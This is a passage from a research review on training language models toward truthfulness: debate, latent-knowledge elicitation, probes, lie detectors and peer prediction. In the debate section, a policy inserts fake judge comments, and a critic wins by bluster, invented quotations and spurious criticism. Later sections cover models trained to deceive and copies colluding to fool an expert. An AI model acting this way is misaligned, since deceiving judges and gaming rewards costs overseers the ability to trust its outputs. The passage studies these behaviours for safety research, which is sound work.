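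When trained without an opponent, the policy learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of its answers contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice still took shortcuts but didn't develop most of these tricks, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

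Some critiques from Bob, the critic, identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem. Bob's instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because his reward depended on Alice losing. A version of Bob with openly adversarial instructions ended up doing the same. The reward also overrode Alice's instructions. When prompted to give wrong answers, she stopped complying and reached about the same accuracy as usual.

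Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, and they don't mind if he lies, since developers will use only Alice's opening solution. But they admit that the transcripts fell short of this ideal, because Bob used bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge find a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". All four debate runs limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critiques grew longer, Bob won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore think that debate training leads to exploitation of the judge by default, and that the rules have to restrain the critic. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

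Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time but got a different result. Kenton and colleagues report that the policy became more accurate, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms and reward hacking got worse. They attribute the difference partly to the problems, which were so easy that the untrained model had little left to learn. Wells and colleagues therefore had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens.

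Accuracy can rise even while the judge is being misled, because unfair criticism does a different kind of damage from persuasive wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and harsh critiques cut these rates to 30% and 10%. If half the answers are right, the share of correct verdicts drops from 70% to 60%. Yet a right answer is now three times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded, so training can still push the policy towards right answers. If the critic wins nearly every time, however, both rates approach zero and the reward no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. This would account for both the rising accuracy in Wells and colleagues' runs and the collapse in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

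A reply from Alice can help a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its response to under 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations and claim that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with one critique. A reply made no difference with the normal judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing for capable judges. Alice's replies were not well reasoned either, and she also used capital letters and accusations.

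The bottleneck seems to be the judge's ability to use what the critic knows. In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic to learn from.

Two simpler fixes did worse than the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, the format that RLHF uses, led the policy to exploit the judge faster. Asking Alice for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. An untrained critic was no better than no critic, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must learn alongside the policy. They also cite contrary evidence from Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of several samples and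 found that adding a critic raised accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

### People as judges

In the original proposal, people judged the debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant saw a true and a false statement and chose one. In the debate condition, they then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy was assigned to defend one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

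Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate (38 of 92 answers correct) to 57.6% after it (53 of 92). Reading a single advocate for one of the statements did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The 507 judgments cover five conditions, so the main result rests on only 92 of them.

The judges' accuracy of 57.6% is low for a label meant to represent truth, since guessing would be right half the time. If the errors fell evenly on true and false statements, these judges would accept 57.6% of true statements and 42.4% of false ones. That 15-point gap is enough for training to make progress if the errors are random, but not where most people share a misconception that the debate doesn't correct.

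Developers could improve the labels by keeping only the confident ones. In the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of participants' verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident. When several people's verdicts were combined and weighted by confidence, the result was right 65.3% of the time. Collecting either kind of verdict for a whole training run would cost too much. Irving and colleagues had already suggested using a reward model instead, but that would give both debaters another fixed judge to exploit.

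AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false belief, to see whether a debate would correct it. Among these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model told to hold a belief may not resemble a person who holds one, so these last figures are better evidence of how models follow instructions than of whether debate can change minds.

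Elasky and colleagues' two conditions help explain this pattern. The human participants knew little about the topics, so the debaters could give them a lot of new information. Claude Sonnet 4 already had most of the answers, and a capable opponent arguing for the false statement could only confuse it. Gemma had more to gain from the debates but may have been unable to weigh the arguments, since its accuracy afterward was no better than chance.

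The same conditions help explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict one another. Several used a reading test in which the debaters could see a passage and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped in this setting, where debaters can win by quoting the passage. When the judge can see everything, a debater has to contribute better reasoning instead, and a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found weak or mixed effects. How useful debate appears also depends on what it is compared with. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an untrained GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, although the advocate was right only half the time, so adding almost any opponent would look useful by comparison.

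### Questions without an answer key

Elasky and colleagues judged programs and logic puzzles, and Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics. Both chose tasks with answer keys so they could measure whether debate worked. Developers don't need debate when they have an answer key, so they have to infer its benefit on other questions from these results.

Debate may help the judge less when the disputed claims are hard to check. If Alice writes that 5 + 8 + 28 is 31 and Bob says it is 41, a weak judge can redo the sum. If Bob says that a minimum wage study Alice cited ignored a recession, the judge has to decide whether the recession matters, and Alice can cite another study that reaches her conclusion. The dispute may never reach a point the judge can settle. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on such questions.

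Mathematics was, however, an unusually hard test in one respect, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning. When Bob exposed a bad step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right, which could mean solving the problem itself. In an open-ended task where the developer also wants good reasoning, a flaw in the reasoning would count directly against the answer. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could point out such flaws in a scientific proposal, such as a hidden assumption or a confounding factor, but they have not tested this.

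Debate also trains less efficiently than a lone judge. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch went towards improving Alice's solutions. Debate also depends on both players trying to win. Two copies of a model that already shared an aim could cooperate to fool the judge, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the theory offers no protection against this. They propose starting debate training early, before models are inclined to collude.

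Anyone who tries debate on open-ended questions also needs a way to tell whether it worked. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, policies that had learned adversarial answers also scored well with a stronger judge used the same way. A high score from the more powerful judge could mean that debate made the answers truer, or only that it made them persuasive enough to fool both judges.

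## Reading truth from a model's internal states

The methods described so far grade what a model writes. As it writes, a model also produces internal data called activations, which are long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites several experiments in which these activations revealed the truth even though the model's output was wrong. If developers could read this information reliably, they could base rewards on it, and a persuasive style would matter less.

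### Reporting and predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave its standard example. In the example, an AI protects a diamond in a building, the SmartVault, by operating complicated machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. A plan that ends with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera looks as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. But the AI can predict the video correctly only if it takes the picture into account, so its calculations must somehow contain the information that the video is misleading.

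The obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the AI's calculations to answer questions in words. Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to know what happened, then ask it about the complicated ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts into words what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

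Suppose the question is "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happened | What the camera shows | A person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a picture in front of the camera | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

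If the training set contains only cases like the first two rows, both reporters match every label and earn the same reward. Training may produce either one, and nobody can tell which from its answers. Adding cases like the third favors the human simulator, because the direct translator loses reward for answering them correctly. If people label 10,000 videos and a trick fools them in 20, the direct translator matches 9,980 labels and the human simulator matches all 10,000. Removing the 20 bad labels only makes their rewards equal again.

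Training only on questions that raters know well produces the same tie between telling the truth and saying what the questioner thinks is true. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that a single wrong label is enough to favour the second strategy if the model can recognise the error.

### Attempts to break the tie

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his coauthors worked, ran a contest for solutions in early 2022. The center received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most proposals tried to find a difference between the two reporters that training could reward.

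The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, while the direct translator's answer depends on what happened. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change with the AI's internal state. But a human simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. This should favour the direct translator, which has less to do because the AI has already worked out where the diamond is, whereas the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But if the AI represents the room in a very foreign way, for example atom by atom, finding "the diamond" among the atoms could be harder than predicting a person.

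Developers could also get better labels from someone who stages the thefts herself, because she knows when the diamond is gone even if the video would fool everyone else. Training on her labels would penalise a reporter that predicts what an ordinary viewer would believe, but not one that predicts what she believes. That reporter would still fail on tricks she could not have thought of. The same objection applies to replacing crowdworkers with experts.

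In the contest, a proposal failed if anyone could describe a plausible case in which it would not work, so the counterexamples don't show that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues thought direct translation might well be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, but wanted a method that would work even if it wasn't.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that this worry applies to any training method that gives feedback only on behaviour and does not favour one agent over another when both earn the maximum reward. Even if every training label is correct, such a method may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training set. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the agent can learn, the method is certain to produce such an agent, because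 only an agent that predicts the evaluator can earn the maximum reward.

In the paper's example, a model is trained on an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. "Is the code correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answer unless the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour, and the paper suggests using feedback from a model's internals.

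### What a probe detects

The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects statements with known labels, such as true and false, runs each one through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. These form a list of several thousand numbers, **h**. The researcher then fits a weight for each number so that

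$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here **w** is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the same function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in RLHF. The model itself doesn't change, and running the finished probe costs very little.

The labels can mark lies instead of false statements. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a lie detector of this kind for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. On a set of role-playing conversations, its AUROC was 0.963, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive answer had a 96.3% chance of getting a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, the detector caught 87% of the deceptive ones.

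Probes can also find information that a model has learned not to state. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. When a model gave the wrong answer, probes usually gave the right one, especially probes on the middle layers.

However, a probe can recover only what the model represents, so it is closer to a test of honesty than of truthfulness. If a model has absorbed the myth that the seasons come from the Earth's distance from the Sun, its activations may represent the myth the same way they represent facts, and a truth probe may label it true. A lie detector would also miss the error, because the model is not lying.

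Probes have a similar ambiguity to the one between the two reporters, because they also learn from labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either one. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that detects the required answer would get the true value wrong every time.

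This happened with a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that was trained to play the game and lied to rivals every time. At the model's last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true value could still be read. Someone who saw only the first score might wrongly conclude that training had taught the model to hide the truth.

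Testing a probe on more honest examples doesn't solve the problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were both 100% accurate with allies, yet one scored 0.080 with rivals and the other 0.986. The training examples have to include cases where the possible readings disagree. The evidence that this helps comes mainly from a game with one-character answers, and the probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals also had about twice as many training examples. Since the prompt states the secret value, the probe may also be detecting a copy of that value rather than anything like a belief.

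To separate truth from what people believe, a developer would need questions that people get wrong but whose answers the developer knows, such as those about common myths. But no training set can include questions that nobody can answer yet, and a probe would be most useful on those.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the subject and the kind of falsehood. Wen and colleagues found that a probe that detected deliberately planted deception failed on misleading answers resulting from ordinary RLHF. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a similar result for models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Probes refitted for that domain could distinguish cheating code from honest code, but general deception probes did much worse.

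### Using probes as the reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, built a reward function from probes. They used it to train Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) later also explored internal signals as a training reward.

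To get labels, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and people's lives, four times each. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split the answers into about 5 million claims and checked them with a web search, much like the fact-checkers described earlier. It checked each claim twice, and the researchers treated a claim as unsettled if the verdicts differed. About 65% of the claims had support, 23% did not, and 12% were unsettled.

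They then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's work:

- One finds the words that make up each claim.
- One estimates the probability that the claim is false.
- One estimates whether a correction fixes the mistake.
- One estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right thing.

Suppose Gemma writes that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910. If the probes give this claim at least a 70% chance of being false, the policy gets it again in a separate prompt and has to maintain, retract or correct it. If it corrects the year to 1911, the reward is the third probe's estimate, capped at 0.95. A good retraction, such as "I'm not sure about that year", earns up to about two-thirds as much. The original Gemma also judges the replies, and any it finds unreadable or too vague earn little or nothing.

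With the full system running, the final answers contained 58% fewer false claims. Gemini judged a claim false when its search did not support it. The table breaks down the reduction, using averages over three training runs.

| What the count includes | False claims per answer | Share of the 58% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections inserted while the policy writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
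| Credit for the claims that the corrections fix or withdraw | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points in the second row come from a change in the policy. The 35 points come from the effect of corrections on the text that follows, since a model that has just retracted a claim tends to continue more cautiously. The gain in the last row is net of the harm that corrections do to true claims. This gain and the 35 points both require the probes to keep running whenever someone uses the model. Even without extra training, Gemma made about 31% fewer errors when it used the same probes and inserted its own corrections.

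The 10-point improvement is still encouraging because the reward graded only how the policy dealt with claims the probes had flagged, not its first drafts. Some of what the policy learned must therefore have carried over to ordinary writing. Several policies trained on document checks improved by saying less, but this one made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons. Fine-tuning Gemma to imitate the labelled corrections and retractions, with no reinforcement learning, left the number of false claims in its drafts unchanged.

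The main attraction of probes is their price. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to grade the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. The probes cost $3,818, making each graded correction about 90 times cheaper. The probes also need labels from Gemini before training starts, which adds to the cost, but a developer can reuse them for as many answers as the run requires.

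The probes also did better than Gemma's written scores. The original model wrote 256 possible replies to each flagged claim, and each method picked the best one. The replies picked by the reward probes fixed or properly withdrew about 34% of the false claims, compared with about 22% for those picked by Gemma's written scores. In an earlier version of the project, training against Gemma's written scores had made the policy state more falsehoods. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that can't be obtained by asking it.

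### What the probes miss

The system caught only 56% of the false claims in the trained policy's answers. Of those it caught, the policy fixed 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. The missed claims probably include many that Gemma represents as true, which are the hardest for a probe to detect.

The policy also learned to abandon correct claims too easily when they were flagged. The probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model maintained between 29% and 44% of these claims, depending on the run, but the trained policy maintained almost none, probably because the reward gives credit for corrections and retractions but not for maintaining a correct claim. In about 3% of answers, mistaken corrections disrupted the text. In an answer about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy retracted its claim that the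 case existed, then kept interrupting itself to repeat that it had never heard of it.

The 58% figure also depends on Gemini, which supplied the training labels and graded the final answers with the same prompts. If Gemini consistently marks a certain kind of falsehood as true, the probes will learn to do the same and the evaluation will not detect the error. The researchers checked samples by hand, which makes a large error less likely. Training on a fact-checker's labels is an improvement over training on people's preferences, but the resulting probe is still a reward model and inherits the fact-checker's mistakes.

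Rewarding a model for a detector's output can make the detector less reliable. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the policy's replies. This seems to have worked for the 360 steps of their run, since the number of successful corrections, as judged separately by Gemini, rose during training. They acknowledge that the safeguard might fail with longer training.

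### A lie detector that decides what to check

Detectors can also help without supplying the reward. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used one to screen each answer in the preference data before anyone compared it with another. Answers flagged as possible lies go to a careful, expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one. A reward model then learns from the resulting preferences, as in ordinary RLHF, so the policy never trains directly on the detector's score.

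The experiment used 65,000 prompts that give an assistant some sensitive information, each paired with a truthful and a deceptive answer. One prompt has the assistant helping an activist plan a protest against a technology company, and states that her personal data has leaked to that company. When she asks how preparations are going, the truthful answer mentions the leak, while the deceptive one praises her line-up of speakers and omits the leak.

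The researchers simulated the labellers with fixed scores. A truthful answer gets 1, a lie that the detector misses gets 2, and a lie that it flags gets −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the simulated labellers prefer a missed lie to a truthful answer 73% of the time, but prefer a flagged lie only 12% of the time. They therefore choose the lie in 36% of comparisons if the detector catches 60% of lies, and in about 12.5% if it catches 99%.

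The main measure was the share of the trained policy's answers that were deceptive but undetected. When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, this share fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The decline with model size was clear when the detector caught at least 80% of lies and doubtful below that. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran few experiments at the largest size.

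The trend is encouraging, since a method that worked only on small models would be of little use. But one answer in seven from the largest model was still an undetected lie, and the detector doesn't account for all of the improvement. The larger models already lied less after imitation training, before reinforcement learning began, which helped to offset their reward models' growing tendency to favour undetected lies.

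A detector can also flag a truthful answer as a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a false positive, but elsewhere that term often means accepting a false answer, so "false alarm" is clearer here. A false alarm doesn't reward a lie, but it sends a truthful answer to the expensive labeller unnecessarily. When the detector's training data resembled the data it screened, and it caught 90% of lies, it raised false alarms on fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all models above 1 billion parameters.

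False alarms became much more common when the test data differed from the training data. A detector trained on another collection of lies flagged over 30% of truthful answers from Alibaba's Qwen models at the same detection rate. Even on the same prompts, a detector trained on other models' answers sometimes flagged more than half of the truthful answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama had written itself.

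In the earlier example of a training run, having experts check all 248,000 answers would cost $18.6 million, at $75 per answer. If 10% of the answers are lies, and the detector catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 3% of the truthful answers, experts would have to check only the roughly 29,000 flagged answers, for $2.2 million. If it wrongly flags 30% of the truthful answers, that rises to about 89,000 answers and $6.7 million.

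One variant drops the expensive labeller and gives every flagged answer a low score. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, this variant produced about as few undetected lies as the full method, even in tests where up to half of the truthful answers were wrongly flagged and penalised. However, every comparison in the experiment set one truthful answer against one lie, and at these detection rates the detector flagged most of the lies too. A wrongly flagged truthful answer therefore usually tied with the lie beside it, and lost clearly only to the few lies that the detector missed. Real preference data also contains pairs of truthful answers, where a false alarm on one would favour the other for no good reason. The researchers did not measure how the training affected the models' other abilities.

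The prompts in this experiment also contained the relevant facts, so a false or misleading answer was nearly always a lie. But many of a model's false answers about medicine or history are honest mistakes. A lie detector isn't meant to flag those, so they would go to the cheap labeller, who may well accept them.

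## Rewarding agreement between models when there is no answer key

The probes and lie detectors in the previous section learned from labels that someone had to supply. Other methods need no labels because developers calculate the reward by comparing several answers to the same question.

The simplest way to reward agreement is a majority vote. The policy answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. The policy can earn that reward by making its answers agree, whether or not they are right. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on science questions ended up giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams, then answered 0 and received the full reward.

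Majority votes don't always fail like this. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains why training on them can go much the same way as training on an answer key. Across a whole batch of questions, unrelated errors in the majority-vote reward should largely cancel out, like the random checker errors described earlier, but an error shared by many questions would not.

### Paying for a useful prediction

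Economists have also faced this problem. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) looked for a way to reward honest product ratings when nobody can check what a buyer experienced. In their example, half of all products are good. Good products please 85% of buyers and the others please 45%, so 65% of buyers are pleased overall.

A disappointed buyer has reason to think the product is bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being pleased. If the website pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she can expect to earn more by claiming to be pleased.

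Under *peer prediction*, the website turns her report into a forecast of the next buyer's report. If she says she was pleased, the forecast gives a 71% chance that the next buyer will also say so. If she says she was disappointed, the chance that the next buyer will report being pleased falls to 54%. The website then pays her according to a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the next buyer's actual report.

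| What the disappointed buyer reports | Chance of matching the next buyer | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 54% | −0.75 |
| Disappointed | 46% | −0.69 |

She now does better by telling the truth, because a truthful report produces the forecast she would make herself. The website can add a fixed amount to every payment so that nobody loses money.

Calculating these forecasts requires knowing how common good products are and how often they please people. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, avoids this requirement by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, as well as answers that are more common than people predicted.

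In the earlier example, 30% of raters know that the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. If these raters expect 40% of people to give that answer, and the other 70% of raters expect only 10% to give it, the average prediction is 19%. The actual share is 30%, so the correct answer is surprisingly common and earns more than the myth, even though most raters believe it.

### Source, target and expert

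Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, predicts their answers and can be much weaker than they are. Each round has five steps:

1. One participant becomes the source and another the target.
2. The expert reads a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, which show how the two tend to respond.
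3. The expert reads the new question and the source's answer, and the researchers calculate the probability it gives to the target's actual answer.
4. They repeat the calculation without showing the expert any of the source's answers.
5. The source's score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

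The participants rotate through the roles, and each one's final score is the average of its scores as a source. The table shows some possible scores on a yes-or-no question.

| Effect of the source's answer | Probability of the target's answer, without and with it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the expert | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Makes no difference | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |
| Misleads the expert | 0.50 → 0.20 | −0.92 |
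| Confirms what the expert already expected | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the source and target may agree completely, but the source gets almost no reward because the expert could already predict the target. A majority vote would give this answer the maximum score.

The method is fairly cheap. Scoring two 8-billion-parameter participants on 37,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter expert took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics chip. The number of rounds grows with the square of the number of answers, so the earlier example of 31,000 prompts with eight answers each would need about 23 times as many rounds. If the chip costs $2 an hour, that would come to about $900 to $3,800, a tiny fraction of what human experts would charge.

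### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, no participant can raise its expected score by changing its answers. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

The proof relies on mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. Suppose that the source's honest answer matches the target's 80% of the time and that the expert knows this. The source scores 0.47 when the answers match and −0.92 when they don't, so it averages about 0.19, which is the mutual information between the two answers. A source that answers at random reveals nothing and averages 0. One that always gives the opposite of its honest answer, while the expert still trusts it, averages −0.64.

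However, honesty is not the only equilibrium. If every participant always answers "yes", everyone scores 0 because the expert can predict each target perfectly without help, and no participant can do better by changing alone. If all participants swap "yes" and "no" and the expert has learned to expect it, they average 0.19, the same as when they are honest. A complete swap is unlikely because language models start out using words in their ordinary sense, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

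The theorem also assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that before seeing any answers they have the same expectations about what each participant will say. Models trained on different data won't. Qiu and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result for models whose priors come independently from the same population. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can expect to gain more than ε by being dishonest if the numbers of participants *n* and experts *m* satisfy

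$$m, n \ge \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

Here *I*<sub>0</sub> limits how strongly one answer can predict another, *L*<sub>0</sub> limits how far the priors can differ, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. In a large, varied pool, a lie designed to suit one peer's expectations has little effect on the average score. But for a yes-or-no question with *I*<sub>0</sub> and *L*<sub>0</sub> both equal to 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts. A smaller pool may be enough in practice, but the main training experiment used only four participants and one expert, so the evidence that the method works at that size has to come from the experiment's results.

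Miller and colleagues illustrate another gap with the example of a yes-man. An employee who has her own opinion and also knows what her boss is likely to think will slant her report towards the boss's view, and no scoring function can extract her opinion alone. Qiu and colleagues' theorem assumes that each participant's only private information is its own answer. But a capable model may also know which mistakes other models tend to make. It could then earn a higher reward by reporting the mistake it expects from the target, much as a human simulator reports what a person would believe.

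### A small expert against a deceptive model

To test peer prediction as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore it without using correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth the size of the participants.

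The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The model regained most of its lost accuracy. For comparison, they also built pairs from an AI judge's marks out of ten. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert worked better than both a judge of the same size and one with 7 billion parameters.

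The experiment shows that a tiny model can help restore honesty in a much larger one. But the damaged model could answer many of the questions correctly before the researchers trained it to deceive, so the new training mainly had to restore those answers. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The researchers also collected all the pairs in advance, so the policy had no chance to find new flaws in the score during training. Wang's arithmetic policies, by contrast, kept writing new answers for their judge and gradually learned its errors.

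In a separate test, the researchers compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. The AI judges' marks predicted honesty worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction scores still distinguished the honest versions from the deceptive ones when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and generally did so better as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues think this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer and has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one does more damage. They saw the same trend with the reading model from the 2024 experiment on persuasive errors, whose misleading answers came from training on approval rather than a prompt.

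Detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes, though. The next table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct. The participating models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

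All the correlations are low partly because correctness here is all-or-nothing. But with the two larger experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one. This is sensible, but the method then needs some labels, and an expert that works on those questions may not work on others.

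The results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore worked well in mathematics, where programs can already check answers, but gave no useful signal in the humanities, where developers have fewer alternatives.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, 2025) uses a related score to reward several models for how they assess another model's answers. The models adjust their policies through repeated play, without fine-tuning, and Chen reports better factual accuracy on several benchmarks. The guarantee again concerns truthful reporting, so it doesn't protect against false beliefs that all the models share.

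### Collusion and shared mistakes

The theorem applies when one participant changes its behaviour alone, but doesn't cover collusion, in which several change together. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants with Mistral-7B as the expert. A single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

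Miller and colleagues suggested making collusion harder by choosing which reports to compare only after everyone has answered. This works against people who have to arrange their lies in advance. It is less useful if the participants are copies of the policy, because each training update changes all of them in the same way, so they can develop a shared habit without communicating.

Honest participants can also share a mistake. If most models believe that the seasons come from the Earth's distance from the Sun, one model's statement of this myth helps the expert predict another's. If the first statement raises the probability the expert gives the second from 0.5 to 0.8, the source earns 0.47. An equally informative truth would earn the same, because the formula has no term for whether a statement is true.

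Such mistakes are common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same claims. Of the claims that two models both accepted, up to 37% were false. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

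$$f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

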